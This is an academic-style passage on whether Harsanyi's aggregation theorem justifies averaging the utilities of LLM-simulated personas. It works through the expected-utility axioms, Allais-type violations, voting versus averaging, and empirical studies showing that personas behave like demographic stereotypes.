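The findings above concern the wording of the question, but the persona's description can also be worded in many ways. None of these studies reworded a description while preserving its meaning and then compared the persona's choices among lotteries, so the effect of such rewording on those choices is unknown.

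In the closest studies, the wording changed along with something else. Song and colleagues translated both the persona and the lotteries, so either change could have caused the rise in risk aversion. Hartley and colleagues varied adverbs such as "very" and "extremely", but these alter the strength of the trait. Ford and colleagues used three statements of preference for each type of item, but these put different emphasis on price and other features, so they describe different people. Ren and colleagues showed that changing one trait can affect unrelated choices, so a rewording that keeps the meaning the same could plausibly affect choices too.

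It is also harder to judge whether two descriptions are equivalent when they describe a person rather than a lottery. "A 50% chance of $100" and "an even chance of $100" state the same fact. "Thrifty" and "stingy" may describe the same spending habits, but they lead readers to different assumptions about the person. A short biography suggests more than a list of age, job and income, even if it adds no facts.

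A first test could avoid adjectives and describe the 34-year-old woman from Sydney in four formats: a list of attributes, a paragraph that begins "You are", a paragraph that begins "I am", and a row from a survey. The researcher would give each version the same lotteries many times and compare the resulting certainty equivalents with those of other personas described in the same four ways. If her four versions value a 50% chance of $100 at between $38 and $41, and another persona's four versions value it at between $25 and $28, the difference can be attributed to the personas. If her versions range from $25 to $45, the estimate depends more on the prompt's format than on the persona.

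## What does Harsanyi's theorem require, and do persona panels supply it?

A researcher can combine personas' preferences in several ways, such as by letting them vote. The usual reason for averaging their utilities instead is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He derived a weighted sum of utilities from conditions on the individuals' preferences and the group's, rather than assuming that utilities should be added. If a persona panel doesn't meet those conditions, a researcher can still calculate the average, but the theorem gives no reason to act on it.

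### The premises

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem for artificial agents that serve several people at once. It has four premises:

- Each individual's preferences among lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- The group's preferences among the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- The individuals and the group all use the same probabilities.
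- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the group's expected utility for any lottery L is a weighted sum of the expected utilities of its m members, plus a constant:

U_g(L) = w₁·U₁(L) + w₂·U₂(L) + … + wₘ·Uₘ(L) + c

The constant c never affects a choice. The weights are the same for every lottery, so the group cannot give the nurse more weight when a question concerns health.

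Majority voting does not satisfy the premise about the group, because majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did with the nurse, the farmer and the student.

Shared probabilities matter because people can agree on a plan for incompatible reasons. Suppose a council has two plans. It could build a library if a new factory opens and a pool if it doesn't, or it could choose between them by tossing a coin. The nurse wants only the library and thinks the factory has an 80% chance of opening. The farmer wants only the pool and thinks the chance is 20%. Both prefer the factory plan, because each expects it to give them an 80% chance of getting what they want, compared with 50% from the coin toss. But exactly one of them will be satisfied under either plan, so if both use the same probability for the factory opening, the equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same for both plans, whatever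 that probability is.

Pitis accepts that the theorem fails when people use their own probabilities, and suggests applying the group agent's probabilities to everyone's utilities. That requires separating what a persona wants from what it expects. Lottery questions help because they state the probabilities. But one of the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used is a national carbon tax, and a Democratic and a Republican persona may disagree about what the tax would do as well as about what they want. A utility fitted to either persona's answers therefore mixes what it wants with what it expects the tax to do.

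### Why the group's utility must be a weighted sum

The proof works with differences between lotteries. Suppose there are four outcomes, in the order library, bus route, pool and nothing. The bus route for certain is the list of probabilities (0, 1, 0, 0), and a coin toss between the library and the pool is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Subtracting the second list from the first gives d = (−0.5, 1, −0.5, 0). The entries of such a difference always add up to zero. By switching from the coin toss to the bus route, person i gains

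Uᵢ(d) = −0.5·uᵢ(library) + uᵢ(bus route) − 0.5·uᵢ(pool)

This gain is a linear function of d, which means that doubling d doubles the gain, and that the gains from two differences add up. The rest takes four steps:

1. Any list of numbers that add up to zero is a multiple of a difference between two lotteries. To find them, scale the positive entries so that they add up to 1, and do the same with the negative entries after dropping their minus signs.
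2. A person is indifferent between two lotteries exactly when their gain from the difference is zero. Pareto indifference therefore implies that the group's gain is zero whenever every individual's gain is zero.
3. Suppose that two differences, d and e, give each individual the same gain. Then d − e gives every individual a gain of zero, so it also gives the group zero, and the group's gains from d and e must be equal. The group's gain thus depends only on the list of individual gains.
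4. Since all the gains are linear, the group's gain is a linear function of that list, and any such function is a weighted sum.

For example, suppose the nurse's utilities are 1 for the library, 0.5 for the bus route and 0 for the pool, and the farmer's are 0, 0.5 and 1. Both are indifferent between the bus route and the coin toss between the library and the pool, so the group must be as well. If the group assigns utility w₁ to the library and w₂ to the pool, it must assign the bus route half of w₁ + w₂. This equals the sum of the nurse's and farmer's utilities for the bus route, weighted by w₁ and w₂ respectively.

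The example also shows why some people reject the theorem. The bus route gives both people something, whereas the coin toss gives one everything and the other nothing. A council that cares how evenly benefits end up distributed would choose the bus route, but the premises don't allow it to prefer either option. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) describe economists' growing wish to take inequality into account, which conflicts with the appeal of Harsanyi's premises.

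Pareto indifference also restricts a group less as it gains members. With four outcomes, three personas whose utilities are different enough will never all be indifferent between two different lotteries. The premise then rules nothing out, and any group utility is a weighted sum of theirs if negative weights are allowed. Pitis deliberately allows them so that a group can prefer the opposite of what a sociopath prefers when everyone else is indifferent. Excluding negative weights requires a further premise, that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer.

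### Equal weights need a common scale

Even with that stronger condition, the theorem guarantees only that some set of weights exists. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey point out that these weights may be unrelated to how common each preference is. A council that gives the nurse 99% of the weight and divides the rest among everyone else in town satisfies all the premises.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gets equal weights by adding a symmetry condition that the group must treat all users alike. For example, if the nurse and the farmer exchanged preferences, the group's preference would have to stay the same. This condition has no definite meaning until the utilities share a scale. Multiplying all of the farmer's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten changes neither his preferences nor the group's, so whether his weight equals the nurse's depends on an arbitrary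 choice of unit.

One remedy is to give each persona's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1, but this makes the weights depend on which outcomes the researcher lists. If the nurse values a library 0.3 above a bus route, and the farmer values the bus route 0.2 above the library, their average favours the library by 0.05. The researcher then adds the closure of the hospital to the list. The nurse finds it so bad that the old outcomes occupy only the top half of her scale, while the farmer's scale stays the same. Her preference for the library shrinks to 0.15, and the average now favours the bus route by 0.025, although neither of them has changed their mind about the library or the bus route.

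Harsanyi had given another argument for equal weights in 1953. He imagined someone choosing between societies without knowing which member they would be. If they have an equal chance of being anyone, each society is a lottery whose expected utility is the equally weighted average of its members' utilities. But this person must first judge whether it is better to be the nurse with a library or the farmer with a bus route, a comparison that the individuals' own choices cannot provide. A researcher could ask a language model to make such comparisons, but the common scale would then come from the model's judgement about whose preferences are stronger.

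### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's sum need not measure anyone's welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Suppose that we could measure welfare, and that the nurse and the farmer are both cautious about their own welfare, so each chooses the lottery with the highest expected square root of it. These square roots are then their von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

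| Plan | Nurse's welfare | Farmer's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 1 | 82 | 10 |
| B | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

A group that adds their utilities satisfies every premise of the theorem and chooses plan B, although plan A produces more welfare. So the theorem does not establish utilitarianism in the sense of maximising total welfare. Pitis points out that any increasing transformation of a utility function preserves the ranking of lotteries. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is special only because it makes the value of a lottery equal to the average value of its outcomes. This property is convenient, but it doesn't show that the scale measures how well off someone is.

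One reply is that choices among lotteries are the best evidence we have about the size of benefits. On this view, if someone is indifferent between a sure outcome and a coin toss between a better and a worse one, the possible gain matters exactly as much to them as the possible loss, and it makes no sense to say that the gain is "really" larger. This reply is only partly convincing, because it rules out, by definition, the possibility that people are cautious about their own welfare.

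A better reply for persona panels is that the aim is to combine preferences rather than to measure welfare, since the nurse persona does not become better off when the town gets a library. The theorem still shows that any group preference that meets the premises must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the personas' utilities, whatever that sum measures. However, someone who gives this reply can no longer use the most natural argument for equal weights, which is that everyone's welfare counts equally, and needs a different argument for weighting the personas equally.

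### A simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on the votes of a persona panel. They drew citizen profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, giving each citizen an age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. They then made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered as the citizens.

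The questions asked citizens to choose between two of 373 outcomes. There were 12,746 questions, and six citizens voted on each. The share of votes for option A became the training target, p, for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training adjusted the smaller model's probability of answering "A", P(A), to minimise

−p·log P(A) − (1 − p)·log P(B)

This expression is smallest when P(A) = p, so if four of the six citizens voted for A, the model learned to answer "A" two thirds of the time. A second term in the training objective kept the model's processing of ordinary text close to what it was before training.

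After training on 10,196 of the questions, the model agreed with the citizens' majority on 90.6% of the other 2,550, up from 73.2% before training. The method clearly transfers a panel's votes to a model. But the test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat outcomes it had never seen.

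The researchers justify the assembly by appealing to deliberative democracy, in which participants hear each other's arguments before they decide, but the simulated citizens voted without any discussion. The researchers also gave the two parties different instructions, telling Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. The trained model showed less political bias than the original, but these instructions and the even split between the parties may have contributed to that result, along with the census profiles.

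The main problem in applying Harsanyi's theorem is that nobody estimated any citizen's utility. Each question used a new draw of citizens and compared outcomes rather than lotteries, so the 76,476 votes can't test whether any citizen satisfies Transitivity or Independence.

It is also unclear whether the group obeys expected utility. In open-ended questions, the trained model named the outcome with its own highest utility 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before training. Mazeika and colleagues describe this behaviour as mostly preserved. But these questions don't test how the model values lotteries, and training a model to reproduce votes doesn't make those votes fit a single utility function.

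### Counting votes and averaging utilities

A vote records which option a citizen prefers but not by how much. Suppose that four personas prefer A to B by 0.1 and two prefer B to A by 0.5, on a common scale. A wins the vote by four to two. But the mean advantage of A is

(4 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5) / 6 = −0.1

so B has the higher mean utility, and an equally weighted Harsanyi sum selects B.

Noisy votes can partly reveal how strong preferences are, because a persona with a weak preference will often vote against it. How much they reveal depends on the amount of noise. The table applies the temperature formula to the six personas, replacing the difference in scores with the difference in utility.

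| Temperature | A's supporters vote for A | B's supporters vote for A | A's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 0% | 58.7% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 1% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 52% | 38% | 47.6% |

With little noise, the vote counts how many citizens prefer each option, but with a lot of noise it comes closer to comparing means, and B wins. The winner therefore depends on a language-model setting unrelated to how much the citizens care. Chance also matters because each question gets only six votes. If 60% of citizens would vote for A, a random sample of six gives A a majority 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time and B a majority 18% of the time.

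Aouad and colleagues show that the standard way of learning from human preferences, which fits one utility function to choices from many people, has the same weakness. Suppose an answer gives 70% of users 1 more unit of utility than its alternative and gives the other 30% 5 units less. At a temperature of 1, users choose the answer 51.4% of the time, so the fitted function ranks it higher, even though its mean utility is 0.8 lower. The ranking would stay the same if the 30% lost a thousand times as much.

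They also show that, under certain assumptions about the data, fitting pooled choices gives less weight to users who answer consistently. Fitting a Thurstonian utility function to each persona and averaging the results tends to have the opposite effect, because a decisive persona gets a wider scale. Neither set of weights has a good moral justification.

As a remedy, they propose choosing the utility function whose ranking agrees with as many individual choices as possible. They prove that this recovers the ranking by mean utility if individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the mean. The six personas' preferences are not, so at low temperatures this method would also pick A. In a simulation with 200 digital twins from the Twin-2K data, GPT-4o-mini gave each twin's probability of preferring one chatbot answer to another for 43,834 pairs. The new method disagreed with the mean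 utility on about 8% of pairs, compared with about 12% for the standard method, even though the twins' preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

This panel comes closer to Harsanyi's premises than the citizen assembly, because Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate utility function to each twin. However, they concede in a footnote that their utilities describe sure outcomes, whereas the theorem requires utilities that predict choices among lotteries. The noise in each twin's answers also sets the unit of its utility scale, and the theorem does not justify treating those units as equal.

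Vote shares have a better justification in Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, who average choice probabilities instead of utilities. They require that any linear statement about choice probabilities that is true of every member also be true of the group. For example, if every member is at least twice as likely to choose A as B, the group must be too. They prove that a group satisfies this condition if and only if its choice probabilities are a weighted average of its members'.

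This approach doesn't need a common utility scale. In one of their examples, 90% of one population and 30% of another prefer *a* to *b*, so with equal weights the averaged rule chooses *a* 60% of the time. Tripling the second population's utilities changes which option has the higher mean utility, but it doesn't change anyone's choices, so the rule still chooses *a* 60% of the time.

A model that reproduced the citizens' vote shares exactly would satisfy this condition, with equal weight for each citizen, but it would have to choose at random. If one citizen in six voted for a terrible outcome, the model would have to choose it a sixth of the time. Running the model at zero temperature would avoid this, but it would also turn the vote shares back into majority rule, which the theorem doesn't support. The approach also still relies on the expected-utility axioms, since it assumes that each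 citizen satisfies them on every occasion, even if their utility function varies from one occasion to the next.

### Are the personas different people?

A panel of six personas represents six points of view only if the model gives them different preferences. Mazeika and colleagues showed that it can when they simulated politicians with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the same model they used for the citizens. The utilities of the simulated Sanders and Trump had a correlation of 0.13, the lowest of any pair. But Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, so a panel containing both would count nearly the same utilities twice. A census profile also gives the model much less to draw on than a famous name does.

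The training result suggests that the citizens mostly agreed. On a question that divides citizens 60 to 40, no model could predict the majority of six random citizens more than about 75% of the time, leaving ties aside. The trained model predicted it 90.6% of the time over all the test questions, so on most of them one side must have had a large lead. Real Americans may agree as much, since nearly all of them would also prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. The twins of Aouad and colleagues were also similar to each other. The probabilities of two random twins on a random question differed by only 10 percentage points on average, though the researchers attribute this partly to the pairs of answers they used.

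A better test has to compare personas with the people they describe. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to answer 15 attitude questions as each person, then compared the answers with that person's own. The questions covered subjects such as trust, immigration and climate, and none involved lotteries.

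| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensions of the answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Variance due to the persona's attributes | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The effective number of dimensions indicates how many independent patterns the answers contain. If λ₁ to λ₁₅ are the variances along the 15 main directions in which answers differ, it equals

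(λ₁ + … + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₅²)

The effective number of patterns in the answers would be 15 if all the answers varied equally and independently, and 1 if a single pattern, such as a left–right scale, determined them all. It is about five for the personas and nearly ten for the people. If the personas' utilities are similarly limited, any weighted sum of those utilities mostly combines the same few patterns, however many personas the researcher adds.

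The second row shows variance divided by the total variance of the human answers. By this measure, people's attributes explain about three times as much variance in the Gemini personas' answers as in their own. Suchecki and Florès conclude that a persona answers like a typical member of its profile. Asking the same persona again does not reproduce the differences between individuals, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation between people that their profiles don't explain.

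Some of the gap arises because people misread questions or answer carelessly, which makes their answers less predictable and adds dimensions. But even if half the variation in people's answers were such error, their attributes would explain only about 38% of the rest. The same attributes explain 70% of the variation in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

More detail about the person helps surprisingly little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 preregistered studies with the Twin-2K twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was 0.20. Their accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses, was as follows:

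| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The default model alone provides nearly nine tenths of the full twin's advantage over random answers. The earlier answers improve the correlation, so the twins contain a little information about individuals. Peng and colleagues list five distortions in the twins' behaviour, including insufficient individuation, stereotyping and "hyper-rationality". The last is a reason to doubt that a twin's coherence is evidence about the person.

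Stereotyping seems especially strong for politics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with survey data from the United States and 62 other countries. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' simulated answers. No model predicted individuals better than the strongest statistical baseline fitted to demographics, and the larger models did not fix either problem. In the citizen assembly, which assigned each citizen's party at random, the party label may therefore have influenced the votes more than the census details did.

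### A typical person may be enough for an average

A good reason not to dismiss panels of typical people is that a population's mean utility equals the average of its profiles' mean utilities, weighted by the number of people in each. Suppose that 60 of 100 nurses prefer the library to the bus route by 0.2 and the other 40 prefer the bus route by 0.2. Their mean preference is 0.04 in favour of the library. A single nurse persona with that preference and a weight of 100 adds the same amount to a Harsanyi sum as all 100 nurses, even though none of them has that preference.

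The same persona would be misleading in a vote. If it always chooses the option it prefers, it votes for the library every time, so a 60% majority among nurses looks unanimous. Estimating vote shares therefore requires personas that differ from each other as much as real people do, while estimating mean utilities does not. The citizen assembly's use of votes is thus a particularly poor match for personas that behave like types.

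The defence works only if the persona's utilities equal its profile's mean utilities on a common scale. The results of Suchecki and Florès are mildly encouraging, because the personas' answers were closer to the typical answer than real people's were. But the models also exaggerated some differences between profiles and shrank others, and each model shifted all its answers by its own amount. Averaging over profiles may cancel some of the exaggeration, but not a shift that all the personas share.

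Such errors can be large. Across the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by an average of 0.352 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that the mean answer of ten randomly chosen people would be about as inaccurate. A panel of 2,000 twins is therefore much less informative than its size suggests. These studies measured attitudes and behaviour rather than utilities, and personas' utilities could be more or less accurate.

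### Coherence can come from the model

To see how a shared influence affects a panel, split each persona's utility for an outcome into the default model's utility, m, and an adjustment for the persona, sᵢ:

uᵢ = m + sᵢ

With equal weights, the panel's average is m plus the average adjustment. Adding personas makes the average adjustment more precise but does not reduce m. For example, if the default model favours the library by 0.3, and the adjustments range from −0.2 to 0.2 and average zero, every persona prefers the library and the panel favours it by 0.3, even if the real population is evenly divided.

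Tests of the axioms can't detect this problem. If m and the adjustments each assign a fixed number to every outcome, then so does their sum, and a persona that maximises the expected value of that sum satisfies every axiom. The smaller the adjustments are, the more the persona's coherence depends on the default model's coherence. The twins' unanimous caution in the Allais problem may be an example.

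Pareto indifference doesn't help either, because it treats the personas as the individuals whose preferences count. A group utility that perfectly reflects every persona's preferences will also reflect whatever the model contributed to all of them. If all the personas prefer the library because of the model, the group must prefer it too.

A researcher can estimate the model's contribution by running the same personas on two different models and comparing their utilities. If the nurse's utilities on one model are closer to the nurse's on the other model than to the farmer's on the same model, the persona descriptions influence the utilities more than the model does. The opposite result means the model has more influence. Models with similar defaults would make this comparison less clear, so the researcher should first subtract each model's default utilities from those of its personas.

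The citizen assembly lacks an even simpler control, which would train the small Llama on answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gives without any citizen profiles, and then measure how often the small model agrees with the citizens' majority. If agreement also rose to about 90%, the census profiles would have contributed almost nothing to the majorities, and the training would mainly have copied the larger model's preferences into the smaller one.

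## What can be aggregated when personas break the axioms?

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a panel only if every persona satisfies the axioms. How much a violation matters depends on which axiom fails and whether the personas all fail in the same way. The average may still be usable if the errors are scattered, but a bias that every persona shares can make a coherent group preference impossible.

### When every persona shows the same Allais pattern

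Suppose a panel of personas chooses between lotteries on behalf of a town, which will receive the money. Every persona prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This is the common-ratio version of Allais's pattern. If the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, it must have both preferences too.

No utility function allows both choices. If $0 has utility 0 and $4,000 has utility 1, the first choice requires the utility of $3,000 to be above 0.8 and the second requires it to be below 0.8. The group therefore cannot both respect unanimity and obey expected utility.

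If the personas are identical, Pareto indifference alone produces the contradiction. The prospect-theory persona that takes the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000 is indifferent between $3,000 for certain and an 86% chance of $4,000, and also between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 14.8% chance of $4,000. A group of such personas would have to give $3,000 a utility of 0.86 to match the first indifference and 0.59 to match the second.

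The group can still rank lotteries, for example by averaging the values that prospect theory gives each lottery for each persona. That ranking is complete and transitive and respects unanimity, but it violates Independence just as the personas do. Many other rankings also respect unanimity, such as those produced by multiplying the personas' values or adding their square roots. Harsanyi's theorem rules out these alternatives by requiring the group to obey expected utility, so without that premise the average has no special status.

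The contradiction disappears if a single persona takes the $3,000 option both times, because the panel is then unanimous only about the first choice. The group can then take the $3,000 option both times too, although this overrules all the other personas on the second choice.

A real town would almost certainly contain such a dissenter, but a persona panel may not. A typical description gives a person's age, job and income but not how they react to a 20% chance, so the model gives everyone the same reaction. The Twin-2K twins all gave the same answer to the Allais problem, one that fits Independence, but a model could just as easily give all its personas a habit that violates it.

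### An average that depends on the wording

In the next example, three personas have utilities on a common scale, and rewording the description of the library changes only the nurse's.

| Persona | Library, first wording | Library, second wording | Bus route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Farmer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Student | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

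The average is higher for the bus route under the first wording and for the library under the second, but the nurse prefers the library under both, as does the majority.

In a panel of 100 equally weighted personas, a shift of 0.2 in one persona's utility moves the average by only 0.002. If all 100 shift by about 0.2 in random directions, the average typically moves by 0.02. But if the new wording shifts them all the same way, the average moves by the full 0.2, however large the panel is. Song and colleagues' GPT-4o personas for Nanjing seem to have shifted together when prompted in Chinese.

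Averaging the nurse's utilities for the library under the two wordings gives 0.5, which leaves the panel tied between the library and the bus route. A third wording would break the tie.

### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

Averaging repeated answers is legitimate when a persona has one utility function and its errors are symmetric around the answers that function implies. It is also defensible when the persona switches between several coherent utility functions on a shared scale, because an average of expected-utility functions is also an expected-utility function.

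Averaging utility estimates is not legitimate when different questions consistently imply different utilities. The prospect-theory persona's answers imply a utility for $3,000 of 0.86 in one question and 0.59 in the other. The average, 0.73, wrongly predicts that the persona will turn down the sure $3,000 for an 80% chance of $4,000. More repetitions make each estimate more precise but don't close the gap, so the average seems more reliable but is still wrong. A researcher should therefore compare the estimates before pooling them. If each has a standard error of 0.03, the gap of 0.27 is more than six times its own standard error, too large for noise to plausibly explain.

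Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object similarly to the way AI researchers usually infer human preferences, which is to use the temperature formula with expected utilities as the scores. This method treats every departure from expected utility as a random error, but people depart from it systematically, for instance by misjudging high and low probabilities.

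A persona might show the common-ratio pattern by taking the sure $3,000 in one choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the other, each 95% of the time. The best-fitting version of the formula predicts rates of 81% and 41%, respectively. The fit therefore describes a decisive persona that violates expected utility as a rather indecisive one that obeys it.

One could add known biases to the statistical model, but someone must then decide which answers are biased and which are sincere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that choices alone do not settle this, even if one favours simpler explanations. The same behaviour fits both a person who pursues their goals imperfectly and a person who seeks what they least want, though the second reading is absurd.

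### Aggregation under weaker premises

Economists have tried to extend Harsanyi's theorem to people who don't satisfy all the axioms, mostly with negative results. One of the more positive results drops Completeness. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give each person a set of utility functions instead of one. The person ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function. If two functions order the lotteries in opposite ways, the person has no ranking between them.

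The set can represent either real indecision or a researcher's incomplete knowledge of someone's preferences. It therefore suits the nurse, whose utility for the library was 0.4 under one wording and 0.6 under the other. If both wordings are fair, she prefers the library to a 35% chance of the best outcome, but prefers a 65% chance to the library. For chances between 40% and 60%, the two utilities don't determine which she prefers.

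Danan and colleagues prove that, if the group respects its members' unanimous rankings, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. (The proof needs a technical condition, which holds if each set can be built from finitely many functions.) With equal weights, the library's average lies between 0.50 and 0.57, depending on which of the nurse's functions one uses. The bus route's average is 0.53, so the group has no ranking of the two. A swimming pool with an average of 0.45 would still lose to both, so such a panel can eliminate bad options even when it can't rank close ones.

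The theorem also allows a group to be more decisive than its members, for example by always using the nurse's 0.6, but it doesn't determine which function to choose. If the group only has to respect unanimous indifference, it may give one of the nurse's functions a positive weight and another a negative weight, which is hard to defend as a way of representing her.

This approach does not help with the Allais pattern, because it keeps Independence. It also does not help with personas that care whether they know the odds. Danan and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud that aggregation becomes impossible, even among people with the same beliefs, once their preferences need not be neutral towards ambiguity (unknown probabilities). Personas may well be non-neutral, as the default Qwen3-4B was. But the result does not apply to panels that see only lotteries with stated probabilities.

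McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, go much further and drop Completeness, Continuity and Independence for both the members and the group. In return, they assume that a single ranking of prospects applies to everyone. A prospect is a lottery over how well off one person ends up, and the shared ranking must be able to compare the nurse's prospect with the farmer's. They then assume that:

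- Two plans are equally good if each person faces the same prospect under both.
- If everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the group ranks plans as the shared ranking ranks their common prospect.
- Swapping people's places in one branch of a lottery doesn't change how good the lottery is.

To prove this, we randomly shuffle who gets whose place in any given plan. By the swapping condition, the shuffled plan is as good as the original. Everyone now faces the same prospect, which is the average of the original prospects. The plan is therefore as good as one in which a single draw from that average prospect gives everyone the same outcome, and the shared ranking determines how good that is. So the group must rank plans by their average prospect, much as Harsanyi's imagined chooser would if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

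This works even if the shared ranking violates Independence, but it has a price. Let the shared ranking be that of the prospect-theory persona, and consider two plans for four people:

- The nurse gets $3,000 for certain, and the other three get nothing.
- The nurse gets an 80% chance of $4,000, and the other three get nothing.

The average prospects are a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, so the group must choose the gamble. But the nurse is the only person affected, and she prefers the sure $3,000, so the group overrules her without benefiting anyone. McCarthy and colleagues show that such conflicts are unavoidable, because under their assumptions respecting unanimity is essentially equivalent to Independence.

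The shared ranking is also a demanding assumption for a panel meant to represent different people. Personas that run on one model may nearly meet it because the model gives them all much the same attitude to risk. The theorem would then be easier to apply, but only because the panel fails to reproduce the differences among the town's residents.

### What near-compliance guarantees

Since no persona will satisfy the axioms exactly, it would help to know that small violations do little harm. Chambers and Echenique (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*. They measure a lottery's value by asking what chance of the best outcome the chooser would consider equally good. If one lottery is worth a 70% chance and another is worth 0%, an even mixture of the two should be worth 35%. Their result requires the largest deviation from such averages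 to be smaller than some number ε.

The library persona that distorts probabilities fails this test. It values a library that opens three days a week as much as a 70% chance of the best outcome, so it should value a 50% chance of such a library as much as a 35% chance of the best outcome. It values it only as much as a 22% chance, so its ε is at least 0.13.

For a persona whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and which always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, there is then an expected-utility function close to its actual utility function. The two functions have the same value for every sure outcome. For a lottery with k possible outcomes, they differ by less than (k − 1)ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.13, the limit is 0.13 for lotteries with two outcomes and 0.39 for those with four.

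The guarantee is weaker if one relaxes Independence directly. The difference is then below n²ε, where n is the number of outcomes in the whole set and ε limits how far the mixing proportions must change to restore indifference. With ten outcomes and an ε of 0.02, the limit on the difference is 2, twice the length of the scale, so it rules nothing out. For the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, ε would have to be below 0.000004 for the limit to be less than the length of the scale.

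These are worst cases, and the real difference may be far smaller. Chambers and Echenique give the example of a chooser who shows the common-ratio pattern, with parameters taken from experiments on people. Raising the 25% chance of $3,000 to 27% is enough to remove the violation. For the prospect-theory persona, which distorts probabilities more, the chance would have to rise to about 33%.

An expected-utility function that closely approximates a persona's values can still rank two options differently from the persona. If the function is always within δ of the persona's values, the rankings can differ when the options are within 2δ of each other. The same limit applies to an equally weighted average across a panel, provided each member's approximation is within δ and all the values are on a common scale. With a δ of 0.13, the average is reliable only for differences above 0.26, so it can't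 reliably rank the library against the bus route, which were 0.03 apart.

Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxes a different premise, that the group must follow its members' unanimous preferences. Everyone still obeys expected utility exactly. When every member likes x at least as much as y, the group's utility for x may be lower than its utility for y, but by at most ε. Nascimento proves that, under this condition, some weighted sum of the members' utilities is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery. For example, if the group's utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a weighted sum matches them to within 0.05.

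This could help check a model trained on a panel's answers. The researcher would look for pairs of lotteries on which all the personas agree and the trained model disagrees with them, and the largest gap would give a lower limit for ε. However, like Harsanyi's theorem, Nascimento's doesn't guarantee fair weights.

Replacing each persona with a nearby expected-utility function and then applying Nascimento's theorem is not a safe way to combine the two results, because the replacements may all agree on a preference that none of the personas holds. Suppose every persona shows the common-ratio pattern, and the researcher gives each of them a utility of 0.73 for $3,000. All the replacements will then prefer the 80% chance of $4,000, although all the personas prefer the sure $3,000.

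### Four ways to repair a panel

A researcher who still wants one group preference has to change the personas' utilities, the panel's membership, the model, or the aggregation method.

| Repair | What it assumes | Whom it may misrepresent |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the nearest expected-utility function | Violations are mistakes | People who really do value certainty for its own sake |
| Exclude incoherent personas | Coherence is unrelated to what people want | Groups whose members violate the axioms more often |
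| Train the model for coherence | Training keeps the personas' differences | People unlike the chooser that training favours |
| Let the personas vote | Only the order of preference matters | Minorities with a lot at stake |

Fitting the nearest utility function is the easiest of these, and any study that estimates a single utility function for a noisy persona already does it. But if a persona shows the common-ratio pattern, every such function mispredicts one of its two choices. If the survey contains many questions with a sure option, the fit will probably favour the cautious answer, so the researcher's choice of questions partly determines the preferences the fit assigns to the persona.

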